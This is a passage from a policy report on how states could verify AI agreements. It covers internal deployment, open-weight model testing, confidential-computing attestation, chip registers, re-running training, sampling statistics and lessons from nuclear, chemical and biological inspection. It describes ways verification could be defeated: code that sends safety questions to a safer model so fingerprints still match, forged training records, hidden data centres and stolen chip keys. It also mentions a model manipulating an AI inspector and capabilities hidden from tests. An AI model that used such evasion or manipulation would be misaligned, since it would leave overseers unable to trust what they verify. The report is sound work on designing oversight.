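Government rules mostly apply when a company releases a model, but a company's best model may be one outsiders have never used. On 15 July, the date the August Risk Report covers, Anthropic's most capable model was Model 2, an internal model that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, though weaker in some areas. Anthropic chose to include it in the report. A foreign institute that relied on testing released products would not have known about it.

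If companies stopped releasing their best models, the public would be safer from some kinds of misuse, but rules triggered by release would no longer apply to those models. The American framework's 30-day period would never begin, and the EU would have little basis for regulating a model that never entered its market. The companies could still use the models to write code, conduct research and train successors, the uses in which automated research and loss of control are most likely to cause trouble.

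METR has shown that some outside scrutiny of companies' internal AI use is possible. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a voluntary pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This suggests that rival companies can accept the same evaluator, at least for a month-long pilot.

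Binding commitments are scarcer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its main safety policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework, saying it leaves necessary flexibility. Outside verifiers have nothing to check on internal use if a framework makes no fixed commitment about it, though flexibility is useful when the science changes every few months.

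An international agreement could deal with this by setting its trigger earlier, for instance when a training run passes a set amount of compute, when a model reaches a warning level in the company's own tests, or when staff first connect it to internal systems. Someone would then have to check that the company had reported the event, which would require logs and staff interviews more than access to the model.

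### Models that anyone can test

Outside evaluators can test open-weight models without permission from the developer or its home state. Once the weights are published, any competent institute can run the model on its own machines, remove the safeguards, fine-tune it and examine its internal workings. This is how the British and American institutes could test Moonshot's Kimi K3 so soon after its release. Rival laboratories can also repeat each other's tests on the same weights, which makes disputed results much easier to settle.

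The weights don't come with the developer's internal test results, earlier versions of the model or training records, so evaluators cannot tell from the weights alone what Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The US government could take Claude Fable 5 offline because Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled. Nobody can do that to published weights, which thousands of people may have copied. Evaluators who get a bad test result after publication can still warn hospitals, banks and software makers to strengthen their defences, but it is too late to prevent the model's release.

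Governments have done little to bring open-weight models into their testing regimes. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework leaves them out. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the article, said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen, because it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

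Outside tests of an open-weight model are most useful before publication, while the developer can still change the model or keep the weights private. At that stage, evaluators need the developer's permission for access, as they do with a closed model. For a Chinese model, foreign evaluators would need consent from the developer and probably from the Chinese government, just as they need consent from an American company and, increasingly, from the US government.

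## How could a state check another's claims without seeing its secrets?

A government that lets foreign evaluators examine its companies' best models risks exposing the weights, the training methods and perhaps military secrets. If it keeps them out, other governments can only take its word. Researchers are therefore designing procedures to answer one agreed question while revealing as little else as possible.

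The basic idea comes from cryptography. As an article on the legal site Lawfare explains, one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other party the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data. The other party never sees the data. In an AI evaluation, the private data would be the model's weights and the program would be the test.

### "The model you tested is the model we run"

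Suppose a company tells a foreign institute that the model its customers use is the one that the institute tested in March. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), outlines a way to check this. In practice it could work as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the test program and on what it may output, such as a single score. The company makes sure that the program cannot copy out the weights. The institute can keep its questions hidden.
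2. The company loads the model onto a chip with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs only the agreed program and keeps its contents hidden even from the owner of the machine. Nvidia calls its version Confidential Computing.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the weights and of the code that runs them. A hash is a short string of characters that serves as a digital fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.
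4. The chip runs the test and signs the score and the fingerprint with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Only this signed message leaves the machine.
5. Months later, the chips that serve customers calculate and sign a fingerprint of the model they are running. If it matches the one from March, the institute knows that the model is the same.

Parts of this procedure already exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and elsewhere, describes a pilot in which UK AISI ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. There is interest in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that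 cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing weights or data.

When that proof comes from a chip, it is only as reliable as the chip's security. A state that extracted the private key could sign any fingerprint it liked. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design Confidential Computing to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that in November 2024 it worked on only one AI chip at a time, while large models need several. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities during 2024 in the versions of this technology made by Intel and its rival AMD. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing usable today, on a limited scale, for computations that are not very sensitive. It expects that governments will need to invest seriously in data-centre security before using the technology for the most sensitive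 ones.

A less elegant solution is to put the test computers in a building that both sides guard. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and operates the machines in an inner room. The inspected state controls the outer room, where it blocks cables and radio signals and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. The verifier can then trust the machines, and the inspected state can limit how much information gets out, even if neither trusts the other's chips.

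A fingerprint shows only whether two files are identical. Companies often change a model between an outside test and its release, and even a trivial change produces a new fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure audit trail that records every change, so that an inspector can confirm that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. Someone would still have to decide what counts as slight, because a few hundred training examples can bring out a hidden ability.

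A dishonest company could also cheat through the code. Baker and colleagues describe a program that passes safety-related questions to a different, safer model. The fingerprints would match because the same program would be running in the test and in the product. Inspectors therefore have to examine the code as well as compare fingerprints.

Even a genuine match covers only the chips the inspector knows about. The company could serve the tested model to its customers and use a stronger one for research in another building. To rule that out, the inspector has to account for the company's other chips.

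### Declaring and counting the chips

The simplest approach uses little new technology. Each state declares in a register where its AI chips are and who owns them. Inspectors visit the data centres, compare the ID numbers of a random sample of chips with the register, and install cameras to check that nobody moves or alters them. Letting inspectors in is a lot to ask of states, but Scher and Thiergart estimated that states willing to do so could set up a register and inspections in less than a year.

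Their report recommends tracking chips more than buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. A developer may also be able to spread one training run over several sites so that no single site looks suspicious. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The millions already in use are harder to trace because nobody has kept a central record of where they went.

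A chip could also report its location. Servers around the world would send it signals and time its replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This would spare states most of the visits, but it again depends on the private key. Anyone who extracted the key could have a different computer in the right place reply for the chip.

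Hidden data centres are the main gap in verification. Satellites can spot large construction projects but may miss a site that is underground, underwater or disguised as an ordinary factory. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting declared data centres during construction to check for concealed rooms, and tracking random samples of chips from manufacture until their owners destroy them. Inspectors would then have reason to investigate a missing chip even if they didn't know where to look for it.

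### Re-running part of a training run

An inspector who knows where every chip is still doesn't know what the chips are doing. To show what they were used for, a developer could keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and regular snapshots of the weights, known as checkpoints. The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, loads the first onto a trusted machine and repeats the training between them. If the result matches the second checkpoint, that segment of the run probably happened as the developer declared.

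The match is rarely exact because AI chips introduce small random differences, and another type of chip may give slightly different results. The inspector therefore needs a statistical rule for how much difference to accept. In some experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, the random differences between runs were small compared with the signs of cheating.

A developer could try to forge the record, for instance by writing "training" code that replaces the weights with numbers it calculated earlier. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order of the training data, and by checking that each checkpoint has memorised the examples it supposedly saw last. But a random order is impossible when the model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and someone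 may invent a forgery that defeats them.

The inspector then has to add up all the computing, because a truthful record of one run doesn't rule out a second run on the same chips. This is hard because a chip may use from under 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the task. Developers also make chips repeat some calculations to save memory, so a run that would otherwise need 10²⁵ FLOP may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who always accepted repeated calculations as the reason for the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could miss a secret run of that size.

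Re-running also exposes weights and code to the machine that does the checking. Scher and Thiergart therefore like a cruder method that needs no access to code. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering users' text questions does not. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The company could still serve text to customers but would struggle to train a large model. Existing equipment could do this. However, the limits might also block legitimate image and video services, and they would become less effective if methods for training over slow connections improved.

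### How many random checks are enough?

Inspectors cannot re-run everything, so they have to sample. Suppose they divide a month of computing into equal slices, each one chip working for one hour, and 1% of the slices contain undeclared work. Each random check has a 99% chance of missing the undeclared work, so the chance that *n* checks all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. With 299 checks, inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

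| Share of computing that is undeclared | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a case | The same share of a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

The number of checks barely depends on how many chips a country has, which makes sampling attractive for large countries. But in a country with a million AI chips, 1% is 10,000 chips. If each carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, together they would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Inspectors there might therefore want to detect 0.1%, which would take ten times as many checks.

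The inspectors also have to sample from all the time on all the chips, because they would never find an undeclared job by sampling only from the list of declared ones. The calculation also assumes that a check always exposes a violation when it lands on one. If it does so only half the time, they need 598 checks instead of 299.

Honest operators will also sometimes fail a check. If random differences between chips cause a legitimate job to fail one check in a thousand, 299 checks have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. An agreement has to specify how to respond to a failed check. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification, then moving to focused investigations or temporary shutdowns if the answers are unsatisfactory.

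Sampling is unlikely to catch a record spliced together from different runs, because every segment reproduces correctly except the one where the runs join. If the record has 10,000 segments and one false join, 299 random checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. The better defence is to run a test that needs little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights, and then fully re-run any segment that looks odd.

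### Six layers of evidence

No single method is reliable enough against a determined state. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could verify compliance with rules on large-scale computing if fully developed.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips keep signed records of the programs they run | The inspected state may have designed the chip or broken into it |
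| Network taps | Devices copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware, and encrypted traffic is useless without the key |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, heat or electromagnetic signals | They measure computing from outside, so the results are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through protected channels | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
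| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states may be unable to check the evidence |

Features built into the chips give the most detailed view, but the same chip then does the work and reports on it. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after production. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

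Separate devices avoid much of this problem, because engineers can design them for security instead of speed and add them to existing machines. But the inspected state will worry that a foreign device is spying on it or could sabotage its data centre, so Baker and colleagues propose simple, public designs that both sides have examined. The inspected state could then scan the devices and take apart a random sample to look for hidden additions.

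A more ambitious device is a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. In one version, a small secure processor sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed box. The processor can record what the chip does or control which other chips it communicates with, and the box destroys the chip if anyone tampers with the box. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Some designs could also block forbidden work, which would make an agreement easier to enforce, but whoever controlled the system could switch off another country's computers. Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any such action.

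Reports from employees are the layer of verification that states could use soonest. Frontier models have needed large teams. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Many people would therefore be able to report a secret project of that size. Inspectors could offer employees rewards or asylum, and meet them regularly in person so that a government could not easily stop them from speaking. This layer will weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering, because fewer people will need to take part in a violation.

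Layers of verification help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each have a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. This applies only if all three cover the same method of cheating. A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught. If inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a forged training record but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build the data centre, and the chance of catching it will be 20%.

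### How ready are these methods?

Four reports by overlapping groups of researchers assess what states could verify and when.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard: developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms would improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and treaties might have to cover that work too. They propose combining simple monitoring hardware in each data centre with a shared data centre, verified by both sides, where the sensitive checks take place.

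The newest report, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), is a joint work by Chinese and Western researchers, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. It examines how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

| Report | Main assumptions | Estimate of readiness |
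|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | States want an agreement, but may spend billions on cheating | Under a year for chip registers, inspections and whistleblower programmes; 1–4 years for proving that two models are the same; 1–5 years for re-running training |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Rules cover thousands of chips working for months; the inspected state may try hard to hide violations | Staff-based methods need little preparation; technical layers are probably open to evasion until research makes substantial progress |
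| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Scattered training, fast progress in algorithms, secret military uses | States cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort |
| Shih and colleagues, 2026 | The US and China can cooperate on some shared risks and need methods that both accept | Methods "vary in maturity" and need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry |

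The estimates conflict less than they appear to, because they assume different levels of access. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about the near term because they think inspectors' physical access can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues expect states to refuse much of that access on security grounds, so they rely more on hardware that does not yet exist. A government that would let foreign inspectors read its companies' code could start verification much sooner than one that would not.

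The agreement between the first three reports is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, as did Miles Brundage, who helped write the RAND paper, and Baker and colleagues thank both Scher and Harack for comments. The three reports' figures are expert judgements, and nobody has yet tested a full system against a state trying to defeat it. The newest report is useful in a different way because Chinese researchers were involved, and a method is of little use between Washington and Beijing if only one of them trusts it.

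Progress has been modest. The hardware firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), describes a pilot that combines network taps and re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to break the methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Re-running is still at the pilot stage two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimate, which is within their range of one to five years. But training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, far more than a single rack holds.

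Work on verification may now get more support. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. IFP recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical skills together.

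### What a secure test cannot settle

These methods are best at verifying physical and procedural facts. Inspectors can count chips, compare a model's fingerprint with an earlier one, and check whether a training run used the data and code that a developer declared. With good enough hardware, they could do all this without learning much else.

Capability is different, because certifying a score through a secure evaluation does not make a poor test informative. Better chips will not fix this problem either, and MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier report, published in March 2026, observes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

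Secrecy can make the tests worse. When government institutes compared their scores on school mathematics problems, they found errors by sharing code and reading transcripts together. A secure evaluation that releases only a score hides the code and transcripts. Evaluators also need to try new prompts, fine-tune the model and change the test as they learn more, which is difficult if both sides have to approve every program beforehand.

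Baker and colleagues discuss some compromises. Human inspectors could see a limited set of intermediate results, perhaps while living in isolation until the work is over. Alternatively, an AI system that both sides trust could examine the model, report a conclusion and then have its memory wiped. Such a system could read millions of transcripts without passing secrets to the inspecting state. But both governments would need good reason to think that it was competent, that nobody had tampered with it and that the model under examination could not manipulate it, and nobody can yet give them that assurance.

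The methods are also less able to detect small amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Someone who has stolen a frontier model needs far fewer chips to use it for a cyberattack, and most of the layers would miss such use.

### Why compute is a weakening stand-in for capability

Many proposals regulate compute in the hope of limiting danger, because inspectors can count compute but cannot measure danger directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties would not trust each other.

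A limit on training compute makes some sense, because the most capable models have generally come from the largest training runs. The relationship weakens as developers find more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in three years, well below a fixed limit of 10²⁵. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller data centres, with many more owners.

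Scher and Thiergart also expect much of the future danger to come from post-training and running finished models, which a limit on pre-training does not cover.

Epoch AI has found that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls steeply from year to year.

These prices are for running a model, however, while most proposed limits count the operations used to train one. Prices can fall because chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, even if the number of operations stays the same. A developer may also use more compute to train a small model so that it is cheap to run. Negotiators therefore can't work out from Epoch AI's finding how fast a training limit should fall. The finding does suggest that many others may soon be able to afford an ability that only a few rich companies can afford this year.

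Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a particular ability indefinitely by controlling compute. They see verification as a way to ensure that governments understand the newest abilities, and can use them for defence, before those abilities spread. Under that approach, developers would have to submit any model from a large training run for testing, whatever they believed it could do. Testing models from smaller runs would need another trigger, such as a result that reached a warning level in the developer's own tests.

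## What do nuclear, chemical and biological inspections teach?

Nuclear plants have for decades routinely used the registers, seals, cameras and random checks that researchers now propose for AI chips. Chemical companies also admit international inspectors. Biology has no equivalent inspections, because governments negotiated over them for six years and then gave up. In all three fields, as in AI, the same equipment and knowledge can serve peaceful or military ends.

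### How the nuclear agency accounts for material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Most countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as states without nuclear weapons. The treaty obliges them to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whether or not they have declared it.

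A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants. It has to send preliminary information about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, so that the agency can plan inspections before any material arrives. The operator keeps accounts, and inspectors check them by counting, weighing and sampling the material. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 200 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 597 kg, the other 3 kg is "material unaccounted for", and inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain it.

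Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container, and a camera records anyone moving it. If both are intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. The IAEA lists several ways a state might try to evade these checks, such as falsifying records, installing dummy fuel assemblies or borrowing material from another plant for an inspection.

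The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into the metal parts of a weapon, and sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a sudden diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
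|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals apply in countries where the agency has not ruled out undeclared activity, and they are not always strict enough. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish a weapon's metal parts weeks before the next one. At large plants, small measurement errors can also amount to a lot of material. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

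### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha. They found the declared material where it should have been. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover.

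The agency had mostly checked whether declarations were correct, but Iraq showed that it also had to check whether they were complete. In 1993 the agency began a reform programme that led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, because tiny particles on a wall or a machine may reveal work that a state has not declared.

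The IAEA now assesses each country's nuclear activities as a whole. If it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work in a country with the Additional Protocol in force, it can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. The agency accepts that it cannot offer absolute assurance, because inspectors who find nothing may have missed something. AI evaluators have the same difficulty, because a model that fails every test for a capability may still have it.

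The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty have never had to accept comprehensive inspections. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions for China, France, Russia, the UK and the US cover only selected facilities that those states voluntarily offered for inspection. For India, Israel and Pakistan, the conclusions cover only specified items.

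The strictest nuclear inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build the weapon. An AI inspection body would most need to inspect the United States and China, which lead in AI and have never accepted comprehensive nuclear inspections. Even a comprehensive agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor. A similar exemption for military AI could cover some of the models that rival governments worry about most.

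### Routine inspections of private chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. It had 193 member states by December 2025, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* (Arias, 2025), written while Arias headed the organisation, reports that members finished destroying their declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes, in 2023. OPCW inspectors also visit ordinary chemical companies to check that they are not making chemical weapons.

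The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Many other organic chemicals also bring a plant under the rules if it produces more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

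The treaty binds governments, which then pass laws that bind companies. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes Britain's system. The department collects information from about 350 organisations a year and sends the OPCW declarations covering the past year and plans for the next. British law also requires companies and universities to admit OPCW inspectors. Arias writes that a third of member states still lack comprehensive legislation of this kind.

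Britain received five routine inspections in 2025. Three were at plants making unlisted organic chemicals, and inspectors took samples at one of them. At that rate, each of the 66 organisations that had declared such production would receive a visit about once every 22 years on average. The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as "cooperative events" in which teams verify the contents of declarations. This system may be enough for an industry whose plants change slowly, but developers would release many generations of AI models between visits.

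### Managed access and the challenge inspection

Routine visits cannot find an undeclared factory. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore allows any member to demand a challenge inspection at a site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. The two sides then negotiate the boundary of the site, while the state records every vehicle that leaves. Inspectors may search departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. At an undeclared site, the state has up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to let it into the site, or five days in total with 12 hours' notice.

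Once inside, the team works under managed access, rules that let inspectors answer their question while unrelated secrets stay hidden. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present, and it can have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it refuses full access to an object or room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object or room is unrelated to the suspicion. No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may join the team.

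No member had requested a challenge inspection from the time the convention came into force to July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), although these rules look like a good compromise. Members had instead asked for other kinds of mission, in countries including Syria, Ukraine and the UK. In November 2026, some members invoked the same article to ask for an explanation of reports that Sudan had stockpiled chlorine weapons, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A request for clarification is a milder step that does not involve sending inspectors.

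A government may hesitate to demand a challenge inspection because it may have to reveal its intelligence, the suspect has days to clean up, and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US and its allies should still have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes on Syrian sites. An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by selecting sites at random, so that an inspection would not amount to an accusation.

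Syria also shows how long a state can obstruct inspectors who are already in the country. When it joined the convention in 2013, it declared 27 production facilities and 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, all later destroyed. Inspectors soon realised that the declaration was incomplete, but as in Iraq, checking the declared items did not reveal what was missing. Syria amended the declaration 20 times over 28 rounds of consultations, and 19 questions remained open when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Meanwhile, OPCW investigators found that the government's forces had used chemical weapons.

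Inspectors also depend on members for practical help and funding. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where a team could enter the country, and 107 had not provided radio frequencies for inspectors to use. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the US had not paid in full, and planned to pause operations in December. An AI body that relied on the US for both money and access to companies would be even more exposed.

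### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without an inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

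In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. By the spring of 2001 they had a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and production plants, and allowed a new organisation to visit some of them at random and investigate suspected violations. In July the US rejected the text and said that further changes could not save it. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed. In December the US tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their conference for a year.

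The United States objected partly because it thought inspections would not catch a determined cheat. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and staff can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. The convention allows or forbids the same organism depending on its purpose, which is much harder to establish than its presence. Finding a dangerous microbe therefore proves little, because hospitals and vaccine makers have good reasons to keep it. Negotiators also could not set a significant quantity, because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days.

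The US also worried about protecting its biodefence work and the secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies. A company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe or the conditions for growing it. A visitor who leaves with a few living cells might be able to grow more of the strain, which is not possible with a trace of a chemical.

The protocol's supporters replied, reasonably, that the text included managed access and that chemical companies had already accepted more intrusive inspections. They argued that visits could be useful without catching every cheat, because the risk of a visit would make a secret programme harder to hide and more expensive to run. The US was not the only country with doubts. Several developing countries objected to export controls on biological equipment, and years of compromise had weakened the inspections that remained in the text. In 2022 members set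 up a working group to discuss verification again, but the convention still has no inspectors.

### How AI compares

| Feature | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A countable input | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Tonnes of certain chemicals | None, because organisms multiply | Chips, but not copies of a model |
| A fixed site | Mostly large plants | Factories, but also small laboratories | Ordinary laboratories | Large data centres for training, far fewer chips for use |
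| A stable definition of what is forbidden | Diversion of known materials | Lists, plus a ban on any toxic chemical meant as a weapon | Depends on purpose | No agreed definition |
| Ownership | Often states or regulated utilities | Mostly private | Private, public and academic | Mostly private |
| Speed of change | Decades | Years | Years | Months |
| Risk that inspection spreads knowledge | Low when inspectors only measure material | Moderate, mainly trade secrets | High | High |

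The chemical regime is the most encouraging precedent for inspecting privately owned sites. Thousands of companies have opened their sites to international inspectors because national law requires it and their competitors face the same rules. A country that joined an AI agreement would need a similar law, or its companies could refuse inspections.

Chemical inspectors have lists of substances to look for, but AI inspectors have no equivalent list of forbidden abilities. Chemical lists also change slowly. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents in November 2019, 20 months after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. At the pace UK AISI once estimated, the length of hacking task a model can complete would grow about 19-fold in 20 months, leaving a threshold set at the start badly out of date.

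New technology is also eroding some of the older regimes' advantages. Arias warns that illicit chemical production is becoming harder to detect because laboratories are getting smaller and automation lets fewer people make more chemicals. Chemical inspections may increasingly face the problems that biological inspections would have faced.

Managed access would help AI inspectors in some ways. A secure AI evaluation could release only an agreed result, just as a chemical test can report only whether a listed substance is present. Inspectors could also choose chips at random, as they do buildings. But a chemical company can log off its computers without hiding what is in its pipes, whereas an AI company that logged off would hide most of the evidence. A five-day delay would also give the AI company time to delete a model or copy it elsewhere, and searching vehicles as they leave would not detect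 a file sent over a network. AI inspectors would therefore need tamper-evident records that began before anyone became suspicious.

AI inspectors might spread dangerous knowledge as well as trade secrets, because a transcript of a model successfully helping to make a pathogen is itself hazardous. In this respect AI testing is closer to biological inspection than to nuclear inspection, since an IAEA inspector can weigh plutonium without learning how to build a bomb. An international body would need strict rules on who could read such transcripts, and might have to run some tests without keeping a transcript.

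### Which nuclear tools might carry over

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) divides the IAEA's work into 24 tools and looks for an AI equivalent of each, for both model development and compute. Most comparisons between AI and nuclear inspection instead treat the agency as a single model to copy or reject. The paper considers whether a tool is technically and politically possible, whether one country could introduce it alone, and how soon it could start. It discusses three of the tools in detail and takes no position on whether the world should create an "IAEA for AI".

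Krawec rates a public database of open information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts typically spend five minutes to an hour a day checking the tags. A version for AI could track new models, research papers, patents and chip shipments. Researchers could build it without permission from any company or government.

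A voluntary reporting scheme gets a medium rating. Some states give the IAEA trade data beyond what their agreements require, or report more often. AI companies already publish some information about new models, and could also report incidents, outside audits and detailed test results. Such reporting depends on the companies' goodwill, although Krawec suggests that the threat of legislation might encourage them.

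The third tool is the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant submits. Its AI counterpart would be a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips, memory, storage and networking equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists.

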